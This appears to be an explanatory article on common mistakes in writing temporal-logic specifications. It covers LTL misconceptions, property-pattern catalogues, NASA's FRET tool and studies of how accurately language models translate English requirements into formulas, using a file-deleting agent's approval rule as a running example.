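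People who take U for W forget that the awaited event has to happen. On the trace questions, the 57 students of 2021 made this mistake in 29 answers, and the 11 students of 2022 made it in nine. Others think the first condition must stop when the second begins. English allows both possibilities, as Prasad and colleagues show with two sentences about a robot. If a robot won't leave its dock until its battery is full, it may stay there afterwards. If its motor is on until it reaches the destination, most people would expect the motor to turn off on arrival. LTL's U never requires the first condition to stop, so a writer who wants the motor off has to add "not m".

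Putting G inside U fails because G r holds only where red stays on forever, so red cannot go off later. Several students wrote the similar formula (G r) U (not r). Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable, but every trace that starts with red off satisfies it, because the second condition of U holds immediately and the first never has to. The formula is therefore equivalent to "not r".

The wrong-step mistake often comes from "and" or →, because LTL evaluates both sides of these operators at the same state. If r means that red is on, the formula (not r) U (r and G not r) requires red to be on and off at once, so no trace satisfies it. Putting an X before the G makes the second condition start at the next state.

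XXX r also describes a single state, three steps ahead. Some beginners think it covers the states in between too. Their formula G(not XXX r) forbids red from position 3 onwards, so it accepts three red states at the start and rejects a single flash later. This mistake appeared in eight answers from the US class before its lecture and three after. The 2022 study had found no sustained evidence of it, and Greenman and colleagues suggest that teaching may correct it easily.

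In LTLf, a formula can also allow traces that are too short or require ones that are too long. The wrong formula in the last row uses only weak next, so a trace may stop after one state, although the sentence requires two. G(r → X(not r and X r)) has the opposite problem because it uses strong next. Each red state requires another two steps later, so no finite trace that contains red can satisfy the formula. Seven answers described this formula as an ordinary blinking pattern.

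### Which mistakes are most common?

The next table adds up the labels for the three groups that took the later surveys in the 2022 study. An answer with several mistakes counts once in each row that applies.

| Mistake | Writing | Reading | Judging traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or added G | 64 | 22 | 4 |
| Other missing condition | 42 | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong use of G, F or U | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong step | 17 | 24 | 8 |
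| Wrong connective or proposition | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing or added F | 13 | 5 | 14 |
| U taken for W | 2 | 34 | 40 |
| U taken as exclusive | 0 | 21 | 11 |

When people wrote formulas, mistakes with G were the most common, affecting more than a third of roughly 176 wrong formulas. When they read formulas or judged traces, the most common mistake was treating U as W. The summary in *Little Tricky Logic* lists the wrong step as the most common reading error, but the paper's table has 24 wrong-step errors and 34 cases of treating U as W.

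The low counts for U in writing do not show that people write it well. None of the five English sentences contained the word "until", so nobody had to decide what it implied. Two of the sentences needed U in the formula, and many people misused it there, but most of those errors appear in other rows because of how they were labeled.

In Greenman and colleagues' 2024 study, people's mistakes differed with their experience of LTL. When writing formulas, the US class made 46 mistakes with G, half before its lecture and half after. The three groups that already knew LTL made 14 such mistakes. Their most common identifiable writing mistake was to describe how a trace ends but leave its beginning open, and all 20 cases came from the "exactly once" question. When reading formulas, these groups most often missed or added an F.

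Prasad and colleagues found that mistakes with G were also the most common in their online tutor, making up 29% of 530 wrong answers. This only weakly confirms the survey results, because the tutor's wrong options come from the same catalogue.

The catalogue may not transfer well to CTL. *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (Killich, Vehlken and colleagues, 2026) searched 7,210 pairs of wrong and right CTL formulas from student exercises for recurring corrections. These corrections explained only 36% of the pairs, compared with 84% for propositional logic.

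### "Red is on exactly once"

A natural first attempt at this sentence is

F(r and X G not r).

It requires some position where red is on and after which red never comes on again. That position is the last red state, and the formula places no condition on the states before it. Take the trace

{r} { } {r} { } { } …

Red is on at positions 0 and 2. The formula is true because r holds at position 2 and at no later position, even though red is on twice. Any trace with at least one but only finitely many red states satisfies it.

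The correct formula restricts the beginning too:

(not r) U (r and X G not r).

For U to hold, some position j must satisfy the second bracket, and red must be off at every earlier position. In the trace above, position 0 cannot be j because red comes on again at position 2. Position 2 satisfies the second bracket, but red was on at position 0. Red is off at every other position, so none of them satisfies the second bracket, and the formula is false. In general, the second bracket rules out any red state after j and the first rules out any before it, so j is the only red state. W would be wrong here because it would also accept a trace in which red never comes on.

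An F formula is true if the part after F holds at the current position or any later one. Four researchers' answers in the 2022 study suggest that they expected F to find the first red state and test the rest of the formula only there. The first attempt would be correct if F worked that way. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

Another wrong answer, which appeared four times, split the condition in two:

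((not r) U r) and F(r → X G not r).

Greenman and colleagues point out that the two halves can refer to different red states. The arrow weakens the formula further, because r → X G not r is automatically true in any state where red is off. The second half therefore holds as soon as red is off once, and a light that blinks forever satisfies the whole formula. A correct way to split the sentence is F r and G(r → X G not r), which requires at least one red state and forbids another after it.

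### Four wrong rules for the file agent

The same mistakes affect the file agent's fresh-approval rule, which requires a new approval before each deletion. Here are four formulas that someone might plausibly write instead, and whether each one holds on four traces.

| Formula | { } { } … | { } {ok} {del} { } … | { } {del} {ok} { } … | { } {ok} {del} {del} { } … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-approval rule | true | true | false | false |
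| G(del → F ok) | true | false | true | false |
| (not del) U ok | false | true | false | true |
| del → ok | true | true | true | true |
| (not del) W ok | true | true | false | true |

G(del → F ok) requires an approval at or after every deletion, because F covers only the present and the future. Writers can miss this because the formula sounds like "every deletion needs an approval". It accepts an agent that deletes first and gets approval later, and it rejects the well-behaved agent in the second trace because no approval follows the deletion. The LTL operators used here cannot refer to the past, so the writer has to rephrase "an approval came earlier" as "no deletion happens until an approval comes".

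Writing "the agent must not delete anything until a human approves" as `(not del) U ok` confuses strong until (U) with weak until (W). U requires approval to happen eventually, so even an idle agent violates the formula if no human ever approves. `(not del) W ok` fixes this, but both formulas let one approval cover every later deletion.

del → ok lacks a G, so it restricts only the first state. An agent that waits one step may delete whatever it likes. Adding the G is not enough, because G(del → ok) requires the approval to arrive in the same state as the deletion and would reject the second trace.

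(not del) W ok, the first-approval rule, gets three of the four traces right, which makes its error easy to miss.

When a model checker tests the file agent with its unapproved retry, the agent fails G(del → F ok) and (not del) U ok. The counterexample can be a harmless run, such as one in which the agent waits forever, which gives the writer a reason to recheck the formula. The agent passes del → ok and (not del) W ok despite the retry, so the writer gets no warning that these formulas are wrong.

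### How much does English explain?

Gordon (2025), in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, argues that many of these mistakes come from meanings that English sentences suggest but don't state. Linguists call such a meaning an implicature if a speaker can cancel it without contradiction. "The agent got approval and deleted the file" suggests that the approval came first, but a speaker can add "though not in that order", so the order is not part of the meaning of "and". A person who expects LTL's "and" to suggest the same order will leave out an X, as in (not r) U (r and G not r). "If" can suggest a later time in the same way.

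Stories have a related effect, because each event in a story moves time forward. One researcher translated the first sentence in the catalogue as (F r) → X(not r and X r). This would be closer to correct if the part after the arrow were evaluated from the moment red came on, as it would be in a story, but in LTL it is evaluated from position 0.

Gordon also considers habitual sentences, which describe a repeated pattern. "The door will open when you approach" could refer to one visit or to every visit, and a writer thinking of one visit will leave out the G. The file agent owner's rule, "get approval before deleting files", is similarly ambiguous because it could mean that one approval is enough or that each deletion needs its own.

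To test these ideas, Gordon reexamined the wrong formulas written by the 29 researchers and the 11 students of 2022. Gordon left out the larger 2021 class because its questions were worded less carefully. The explanations fit 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25. In 23 of these 24 cases, the writer left out something the English implied, and in the other, the writer added something.

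However, 18 of the 24 cases fall into a single category, habitual sentences. Greenman and colleagues had already labelled 17 of those 18 as a missing or added G, so for these Gordon proposes a cause for a known pattern. Of the remaining 22 mistakes, the linguistic account covers at most six.

The proposed cause is also less convincing for some sentences. Seven of the 18 habitual cases come from sentences that begin with "whenever", which normally signals repetition. Gordon points out that "whenever" can introduce a single event at an unknown time, as in "Whenever Tom commits that fix I must merge", but a sentence about a light that goes off and on again is hard to read that way. Some of these writers may have understood the English but believed that an LTL formula applies to every state by default. The reading errors support this explanation, since people added a G to r → XXX r when they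 had no English sentence to misread.

The evidence for "and then" comes from fewer cases, but some of it is from outside Gordon's data. The slides for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) include a sample answer that rejects a trace for the formula F r and F g because green comes before red, although the formula doesn't specify their order.

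Gordon did all the labelling alone and chose the categories after looking at the mistakes, which makes a good fit easier. For one sentence, the published table lists four explained mistakes by researchers but only two labels, so the researchers' total may be 10 instead of 12. Gordon acknowledges that some of the mistakes may be random slips and that some participants may not have been native speakers of English. A stronger test would give one group the original sentences and another group versions with "at every moment" written out. If habitual English is the cause, the second group should leave out far fewer Gs.

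## How do catalogues of property patterns help?

Many of the mistakes above come from writing a formula from scratch. A catalogue of property patterns provides ready-made formulas with placeholders for the writer's own propositions. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett described the best-known catalogue in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999). They took the idea from design patterns, which programmers use for recurring problems in code. In their opening example, it takes five nested untils to express in LTL that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there.

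### Patterns and scopes

A pattern describes what has to happen, and a scope picks out the part of the run in which it has to happen. These are the five basic patterns, with their formulas for the whole run:

| Pattern | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never holds | G(not P) |
| Universality | P always holds | G P |
| Existence | P holds at some point | F P |
| Precedence | P does not hold before S has held | (not P) W S |
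| Response | S holds at or after every P | G(P → F S) |

Bounded existence limits how often P may occur, and chain patterns extend precedence and response to sequences of events. Each pattern can have any of five scopes:

- Globally: the whole run.
- Before R: from the start up to the first R.
- After Q: from the first Q onwards.
- Between Q and R: every stretch from a Q to the next R.
- After Q until R: the same, but a stretch also counts if R never comes.

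A stretch includes the state where it begins and leaves out the state where it ends.

The file agent's first-approval rule, (not del) W ok, follows the precedence pattern with a global scope, while the faulty rule G(del → F ok) follows the response pattern. According to the catalogue's page *Response Property Pattern*, precedence requires a cause before each effect, and response requires an effect after each cause. Someone choosing between these descriptions has to think about the order of events.

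The 1999 paper's notes on precedence require S to come strictly before P, but the formula in the table, from Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, also accepts a state in which both hold.

### What do people actually specify?

Dwyer and colleagues tested whether real specifications fall into so few types by collecting 555 of them from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. They matched 511, or 92%, to a pattern. Response accounted for 245, universality for 119 and absence for 85, together about 80% of the sample. About 80% of the specifications had a global scope.

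The 92% is a little high. The team, its collaborators and its students wrote 139 of the specifications after the catalogue existed, and all of those matched. Without them, the figure is 372 out of 416, or 89%. Another 49 matches were variants of response that the team found during the survey and then added to the catalogue. The main finding doesn't depend on these choices, because response, universality and absence were also the most common patterns among the 251 specifications by outsiders.

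About ten of the 555 specifications were clearly wrong, because the formula contradicted its English description or made no sense. This is a minimum, since a plausible formula for the wrong requirement would have gone unnoticed. The sample entry in Specification Patterns' *Survey of Property Specifications* also labels a CTL formula as LTL, but this mistake is harmless because removing the path quantifiers gives an equivalent LTL formula.

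The survey could not show that patterns make specifications more accurate. Dwyer and colleagues believed that they do, but their evidence was mostly anecdotes from teaching, and they called for experiments. Czepa and colleagues later ran an experiment with templates, and its results support this belief.

### Response between Q and R

Suppose an agent works in sessions. Let start mean that a session opens, end that it closes, err that an error occurs and rep that the agent reports an error. In every session that closes, each error must be followed by a report before the session ends. This is response between start and end. A writer without a catalogue might go through three attempts:

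1. G(start → G(err → F rep))
2. G((start and F end) → ((err → F rep) U end))
3. G((start and F end) → ((err → ((not end) U rep)) U end))

The catalogue's formula is

G((start and not end and F end) → ((err → ((not end) U (rep and not end))) U end)).

The following traces all continue with empty states forever.

| Trace | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {start} {err} {rep} {end} … | true | true | true | true |
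| {start} {rep} {end} {err} … | false | true | true | true |
| {start} {err} {end} {rep} … | true | true | false | false |
| {start} {err} {rep, end} … | true | true | true | false |
| {start} {err} { } … | false | true | true | true |

Attempt 1 still applies after the session closes, so it rejects the second trace because of an error that occurs then. Attempt 2 ignores errors after the session closes, but a report after that point can still satisfy its F rep. Attempt 3 fixes this by requiring the session to stay open until the report. It still accepts a report in the state where the session closes, although the catalogue counts that state as outside the session.

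The last trace contains an unreported error in a session that never closes. All the formulas with "F end" accept it, because they apply only to sessions that close. If the agent might crash and leave a session open, the writer needs "after start until end" instead:

G((start and not end) → ((err → ((not end) U (rep and not end))) W end)).

This rejects the last trace. Both catalogue formulas allow one report to answer several errors, as response always does.

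Copying a formula is safer than deriving it, provided the catalogue is right. *Formalization and Verification of Property Specification Patterns* (Bryndin, 2010) gave the patterns and scopes exact definitions and checked many of the LTL formulas against them by hand. Most of those formulas were correct, but the informal definitions were sometimes ambiguous. For example, suppose a backup must occur between start and end, and the trace is {start} {backup} {start} {end}. The catalogue's diagram suggests a single stretch that contains the backup. Under the formula, another stretch begins at the second start and contains no backup, so the formula is false.

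Bryndin also removed an unnecessary "not R" from several formulas. The "not end" near the beginning of the session formula is unnecessary for the same reason, because the final "U end" holds at once if end is already true. Bryndin's proofs cover the combinations behind 89% of the surveyed specifications, but they cover response only for the global scope, so they don't cover the session formula.

### Time, probability and robots

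Several later catalogues extend this one. *Events in Property Patterns*, by Chechik and Păun, added events, which are changes in a variable's value. In 2005 Konrad and Cheng published real-time patterns and a restricted English grammar whose sentences correspond to formulas. A typical sentence means that if R holds, then S holds after at most 5 time units.

Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) summarise the work on probabilistic patterns in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*. Grunske's ProProST (2008) has eight patterns drawn from the literature, each with a structured English form and a formula in a probabilistic logic. In 2015, Autili and colleagues, including Grunske, combined the ordinary, real-time and probabilistic patterns in one framework, with a tool, PSPWizard, for building formulas from it. Menghi and colleagues made a catalogue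 for robot missions. For example, the requirement that a robot keep returning to rooms a and b is written as GF a and GF b. The later QUARTET catalogue adds quantities to such missions using PCTL with rewards, which are numbers attached to a model so that a formula can also limit something like expected energy use.

A common probabilistic pattern is probabilistic response. One of Mavridou and colleagues' examples concerns an aircraft system that has to notice when something enters the runway. In English, whenever there is an incursion, the detector must detect it within 10 time steps with probability greater than 0.9999. In PCTL this is

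P≥1[G(incursion → P>0.9999[F≤10 detected])].

The inner part requires that, from any state with an incursion, the probability of detection within 10 steps exceeds 0.9999. The outer part requires this to hold at every point of the run with probability 1. If the 0.9999 bound were moved to the outer part, a system could meet the requirement simply because incursions are rare.

### Structured English in FRET

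NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers type requirements in a restricted English and translates them into formulas. Since its probabilistic extension in December 2025, a requirement has had up to seven fields. The runway requirement fills them like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | left out, so the whole run |
| Condition | whenever incursion |
| Component | the detector |
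| Shall | shall |
| Probability | with probability > 0.9999 |
| Timing | within 10 ticks |
| Response | satisfy detected |

Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory in a FRET requirement. If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", so forgetting "always" produces a much weaker requirement. A condition introduced by "whenever" applies in every state where it is true, while one introduced by "upon" applies only when it becomes true.

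FRET has a template for each combination of scope, condition, timing and probability. It used to have 160, from eight scopes, two condition options and ten timings multiplied together. The extension added "whenever" as a third condition option, along with the probability field, and brought the total to 560. Mavridou and colleagues count 240 templates without a probability bound and 320 with one, although the options they list would give 240 of each.

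An algorithm assembles the formulas from smaller parts. Mavridou and colleagues proved that it always terminates and produces a grammatical formula. To test whether the formulas also have the right meaning, they generated more than 7,000 small random Markov chains. For each chain, a separate program called an oracle computed from the template's definition whether the requirement should hold. It listed every path, kept those that satisfied the requirement ignoring its probability bound, and compared probabilities along those paths with the bound. The model checker PRISM then evaluated the generated formula on the same chain, and any disagreement indicated an error.

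The tests revealed a mistake that the team had missed, even though they know these logics well. For requirements that apply while the system is in some mode, they had chosen an operator that imposes no constraint if the mode never ends, so a system could have stayed in the mode forever without meeting the requirement. Like U and W, the chosen operator and the correct one differ only on runs where the awaited event never happens.

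As the paper describes it, the oracle compares each path's probability with the bound separately, whereas PCTL adds up the probabilities of all the paths that satisfy the formula. If detection can happen along two paths with probability 0.5 each, the PCTL probability is 1, but neither path alone would reach a bound of 0.9. Either the program adds up the probabilities in a step that the paper omits, or the two methods should disagree on such models.

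The team then tried to express 391 existing requirements and succeeded with 334, or 85%:

| Source | Expressed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Grunske's collection | 108 | 133 |
| Papers that cite Grunske | 175 | 199 |
| A public benchmark set | 30 | 38 |
| An aircraft company's project | 21 | 21 |

They had already excluded requirements that need another logic, such as those with rewards. Of the 57 failures, 49 involved features that the older FRET also lacked, such as a time window that doesn't begin at zero. For example, a requirement might limit the probability that a queue fills up between 0.5 and 2 time units from now.

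As in the 1999 survey, a few forms covered most of the requirements. Five of the 560 templates covered 70% of the 334 requirements, and only 43 were used at all. Just 14 requirements used a scope, but seven of those were among the company's 21 requirements. The company's engineers were surprised that scopes were so rare elsewhere, because modes are common in control software. Published examples may therefore make real specifications look simpler than they are.

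A requirement expressed in FRET may still not match what its owner meant. Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours discussing the company's 21 requirements with a partner who already knew formal logic. Even so, the English version of one requirement in the paper gives the probability threshold as "0.99%", while its formula has 0.9999. Testing the templates could not find this error, because it is in the number rather than the template.

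### Do people understand the sentences?

A pattern sentence has an exact meaning, but readers may misread it. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, using HanforPL, a language based on Konrad and Cheng's patterns. They showed participants a sentence and a diagram of when the conditions R and S were true, and asked whether the behaviour satisfied the sentence. Software determined the right answers. The study had 68 questions on 17 patterns, and its analysis includes 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers.

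The 26 people with no training in HanforPL got 75% right, and the ten with some training got 79%, which is not a significant difference. Guessing would give about 50%. Experience in formal logic correlated strongly with the score (0.65), while experience in requirements engineering did not correlate significantly. Some phrases caused most of the trouble:

| Phrase | Formal meaning | Correct |
|---|---|---|
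| once R becomes satisfied | R being true from the start does not count | 11–17% |
| then S holds afterwards | S must hold immediately afterwards | 42–53% |
| if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second | S may hold at the same moment as R | 47% |
| R holds after at most 2 seconds | R must stay true from then on | 53% |
| if R holds, then S holds as well | S may also hold without R | 64% |

The scores for "becomes satisfied" are far below chance, so most participants misread it the same way. They seem to have assumed that R had become true just before the diagram began. FRET's "upon" has the meaning they expected, since it also applies when the condition is true at the start. An engineer who moves from one tool to the other could misread a familiar phrase.

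The phrase "after at most" has two meanings in HanforPL. In "R holds after at most 2 seconds", R has to stay true, but in "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second", S only has to be true for a moment. Henkel and colleagues noticed the inconsistency before the study and left it in to see which meaning people preferred. About 90% of people understood the momentary meaning correctly, so the researchers recommend adding "persistently" to the first sentence.

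The overall scores probably understate how well people understand everyday requirements, because Henkel and colleagues chose many questions to target awkward cases. Participants did much better on simple patterns, with 99% of answers correct for universality. However, the study tested only the global scope, and it used letters instead of real conditions. Participants also read sentences but never had to choose one.

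### Choosing and combining patterns

Users of a catalogue still have to work out which pattern a requirement needs. In a 2003 experiment, students, researchers and instructors took a 30-minute tutorial and were then asked to find the pattern and scope for English requirements. Mondragon and Salamah list the ten requirements and the expected answers in *Supporting Documentation for the 2003 SPS-Prospec Experiment*. One requirement was that a list must be emptied before it can be deleted. Six people chose precedence with a "before" scope, which needs three propositions, although the requirement has only two.

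The expected answer was absence of deletion after the list becomes non-empty until it is empty again. That formula simplifies to G(deleted → empty), which is universality with a global scope, so two quite different choices from the catalogue are right. Precedence with a global scope, (not deleted) W empty, most resembles the English because of the word "before", but it is wrong. A new list is usually empty, so the formula is true from the first state and never restricts anything afterwards.

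Filling a placeholder with something more complex than a single condition can also change a pattern's meaning. Salamah, Gates and colleagues, in *Verification of Automatically Generated Pattern-Based LTL Specifications*, give the example of a delete button that should become available only after an administrator logs in and then opens the main window. This is existence before R, where R is the button becoming available and P is the sequence "login, then window". The pattern's formula is

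G(not R) or ((not R) U (P and not R)).

Replacing P with login and X((not window) U window) produces a formula that accepts {login} {button} {window}, where the button appears too early. The "not R" next to P applies only to the state where the sequence begins. To cover the whole sequence, P and not R has to become

login and not R and X((not window and not R) U (window and not R)).

Salamah and colleagues worked out templates that make this kind of correction automatically.

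The fresh-approval rule runs into a similar problem. The 1999 paper warns that precedence does not pair each effect with its own cause, so one approval can permit many deletions. A writer might try to fix this by requiring that ok precede del after each deletion until the next one. That makes P, Q and R all equal to del, and the catalogue's formula then begins G((del and not del) → …), which is true of every run. By default a stretch includes its first state and excludes its last, but this rule has to ignore the deletion that starts the stretch and check the one that ends it. The catalogue's notes explain how to change both boundaries, but the writer has to notice that the defaults don't fit this rule.

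## Can language models write the formulas?

A writer using a catalogue still has to find the right pattern. A language model can instead translate the English sentence directly into a formula. In 2026, several teams measured how often these formulas are correct, and their results ranged from 24% to 97%. Newer models do better, but that explains only part of the range. GPT 5.2 scored 83% in one study and at most 50% in another, because the studies used different sentences and graded the answers differently.

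### From sentence to graded formula

A translator given the sentence "the agent must not delete anything until a human approves" first chooses the propositions, here del and ok. It then maps phrases to them, so that "a human approves" becomes ok. Finally, it places the operators, which gives (not del) W ok. Researchers grade the answer by comparing it with a reference formula.

Comparing the model's formula with the reference as text would reject some correct answers, because the same rule can be written in many ways. Most studies test entailment instead. A formula φ entails ψ if every trace that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, and a program can check this by searching for a trace that satisfies φ and violates ψ. The formulas are equivalent if each entails the other. If a model uses U where the reference uses W, its formula entails the reference but the reference does not entail it, so the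 model's formula is wrong because it is too strict.

The test works only if both formulas use the same propositions. If the model writes `file_removed` where the reference has `del`, the checker treats them as unrelated facts. Researchers can avoid this by supplying the propositions, but then the model no longer has to choose them, which is a real part of the job. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models turned "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute" into a single proposition, which hides two separate facts.

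### Scores from 24% to 97%

Danso and colleagues tested seven models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on sentences from textbooks and from the 2022 study of human errors. On average, 24% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference. The strongest models reached over 61% when they built each formula from Python objects. In this form, G(del → F ok) becomes

Always(LImplies(del, Eventually(ok))),

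with del and ok as objects too. Each operator has a fixed number of slots, which prevents stray brackets and missing arguments. It does not prevent a well-built formula with the wrong meaning.

Only about half of the outputs were well-formed. The study generally left malformed formulas out of its accuracy figures, but if the 24% average includes them, about half of the well-formed formulas were correct. One prompt also forbade past-time operators but listed them as permitted. The best single result was 72% with Python objects and 66% with the simplest prompt, so the best models gained much less from Python than the averages suggest.

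*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write formulas. The model scored 27.8% on part of VERIFY, a collection of 218,871 requirements whose formulas are five levels deep on average. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa) tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents, and GPT-5.2 had the highest first-attempt success rate, 83%. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples, and only 35–50% of its LTL formulas were correct. The highest scores are in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on robot instructions.

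| Study | Model | Sentences | Propositions | Grading | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danso and colleagues | Seven models, average | Textbooks and human-error study | Given | Entailment both ways | 24% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Own 3B model | VERIFY | Given | Entailment both ways | 28% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Benchmark with placeholders | Given | Rule-based comparison | 35–50% |
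| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5.2 | 15 real requirements | Free | By hand | 83% |
| Schön and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Three sets of robot instructions | Given | Entailment both ways | 74–97% |

### Why the same model gets different scores

The two results for GPT 5.2 cannot both be its general success rate. Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any sensible propositions and judged by hand whether each formula matched the requirement. For their first requirement, GPT 5.2 produced

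(f or not a) → X e.

The formula has no G, so it restricts only the first two states of a run. People leave out G more often than any other part when they write formulas, and doing so is an error unless the requirement concerns only the moment when the system starts. All 30 answers to this requirement passed. The sample is also so small that one requirement can move the score by almost seven points.

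Wang and colleagues, by contrast, probably scored the models too low. Their checker recognises reordered arguments and some other standard rewritings, but it doesn't test for full equivalence, so it can reject a correct formula. The English instructions are a bigger problem. One STL instruction makes q follow from p and adds that "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". GPT-5.2 wrote G[3,12](p → q), which applies the rule from time 3 to time 12. The reference is G(p → G[3,12] q), which requires q to hold from 3 to 12 time units after each time p holds. The English supports the model's answer at least as well, but it was marked wrong. In addition, 114 instructions appear in the benchmark with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator could get a perfect score.

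Two studies used the VERIFY collection, so their results allow a rough comparison of older and newer models. Quansah and Bonnah gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet five examples, and 15% of its formulas were correct. Danso and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 on 56 security requirements from the collection, after supplying the propositions and slightly tidying the English. They reported that 38–59% of its formulas were correct, depending on the prompt. Those percentages correspond to 12 to 19 correct formulas out of 32, so the calculation seems to have left out 24 of the 56. If those 24 count as failures, the range falls to 21–34%, which is still above 15% but a much smaller improvement than the published figures imply.

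Claude 4.5 also translated 56 sentences from the human-error material. When given the propositions, it got 46–54% right. The 2021 students did about as well when writing formulas, at 53%, although the two sets of sentences were not identical.

### Current models

Schön and colleagues used three test sets and checked every answer for equivalence using the program Spot. They ran the two current models once each.

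| Test set | Size | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting places, moving objects, taking photos | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Nested formulas about five colours | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% |

These results are much better than those of the 2025 models, but the tests differ too much to show how much of the improvement comes from the models. The rover commands combine up to three requirements from eleven families of patterns, so they resemble entries in a catalogue. The colour sentences have more deeply nested formulas, and both models still get about one in four of them wrong.

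Some of the remaining errors may again come from the English. To explain nesting, Schön and colleagues use the instruction that whenever a robot is at street 5, it must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. Their formula is

G(street_5 → ((not parking_lot_2) U house_4)).

The strong until requires the robot to go to house 4 after every visit to street 5. Someone who meant only to keep it out of the parking lot would want weak until (W). A translator that used W would fail the equivalence test, even though the sentence allows that reading.

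The study's main purpose was to find a translator small enough to run on a robot. In its solution, a small classifier answers fixed questions, such as whether the instruction forbids a place and which place it names, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. For nested formulas, the classifier works level by level, choosing one operator or proposition for each open position. Every output is well-formed. The translator scored 80%, 66% and 95% on the three sets. It matched or beat the best fine-tuned language models that could run locally but scored below the two large models.

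### How much depends on the grader

Signal temporal logic adds numbers to the task. A requirement to be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more at some point in the next half hour becomes

F[0,1800](altitude > 3048 and speed ≥ 102.89)

in seconds, metres and metres per second. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, built a benchmark in which 73% of the requirements need some such calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 got 26% of the English ones right.

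A second score in the study suggests that arithmetic wasn't the main problem. This score compares only the arrangement of operators, ignoring all the numbers and basic conditions, and it was only 28%. The marking was also strict, because software compared the formulas piece by piece and could reject an equivalent formula with a different structure. When people judged 100 of the English answers by meaning, Claude's score rose to 53%, matching that of a small model that Ye and colleagues had trained on the benchmark. The small model's score had risen only from 51%, presumably because it had learned to write formulas in the same form as the references.

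When a language model grades the formulas, the score can depend on which model is used. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) studies translation into alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents can guarantee whatever the others do. Given a few examples, GPT-5.4 scored 86% when the open model Llama 3.3 judged its answers, but 63% when GPT-5.4 judged the same answers itself. As a judge, GPT-5.4 often rejected a formula only because a proposition had a different name, such as patient_discharged for discharged. Human experts reviewed some of the disputed cases and sided with Llama 160 times and with the stricter judges 26 times.

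### Operators in the wrong place

Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that were neither contradictory nor trivially true. In 41, an operator covered the wrong part of the formula. Another 28 used the wrong temporal operator, most often by confusing U, W and a related operator called release. Seventeen had wrong, missing or invented propositions.

One of their examples of wrong scope is (p U q) → r in place of p U (q → r). On the trace

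{p} {q} { } { } …

the intended formula is true, because q is false in the first state and q → r therefore holds there at once. The model's formula is false, because p U q holds at the start and r does not. Both formulas contain the same symbols in the same order, and only the brackets differ.

Danso and colleagues also identify wrong scope as the main source of error, including in their test on security requirements. Short sentences offer fewer chances to get the scope wrong. For LTL instructions with at most two propositions, Wang and colleagues attribute 53% of errors to confused operators and 42% to scope or nesting.

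When models have to choose the propositions as well, other mistakes become common. Newcomb and Ochoa recorded 32 cases in which the formula left out part of the requirement and 29 with a badly formed proposition. The hardest of their requirements allowed manual override except under two special conditions, e and h. A typical answer was

G((a and not e and not h) → X p),

where a means that automatic control is active and p that override is permitted. This makes the system permit override when neither condition holds. It places no restriction on what happens when one does, so a system that always permits override satisfies it. The prohibition needs a clause of its own, such as G((e or h) → not p). Across the six models, only 17% of first attempts at this requirement were correct.

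A formula that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong, because a faulty agent can satisfy it without producing a counterexample. With the simplest prompting method, 14 of the 54 formulas that Claude 4.5 wrote for the human-error sentences were strictly weaker than the reference, and four were strictly stronger. The formulas for the security requirements showed no clear tendency in either direction.

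Like people, language models judge traces better than they write formulas. When Danso and colleagues gave models the formula and trace as Python objects, the models correctly classified about 80% of traces as satisfying or violating the formula, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes. With the plainest prompt, average accuracy was below 60%.

None of these test sets includes a probability bound, so the scores do not apply to PCTL. The writer of a PCTL formula must make all the same choices and also decide where the bound goes, a choice that changed the meaning of the runway requirement. Models often misplace operators in LTL, so a reviewer should check the position of the bound as carefully as its value.

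### Partial translations and abstaining

An early answer to these errors was to show the user how the model had reached its formula. The system nl2spec (Cosler et al., 2023) prompts a language model for the final formula and a list of sub-translations, each pairing a phrase with a piece of logic. For the file agent, the list might pair "a human approves" with ok, and "no deletion until a human approves" with (not del) U ok. A user who spots the wrong "until" operator can correct that entry and run the translation again without rewriting the whole formula, but spotting it requires knowing the difference between U and W.

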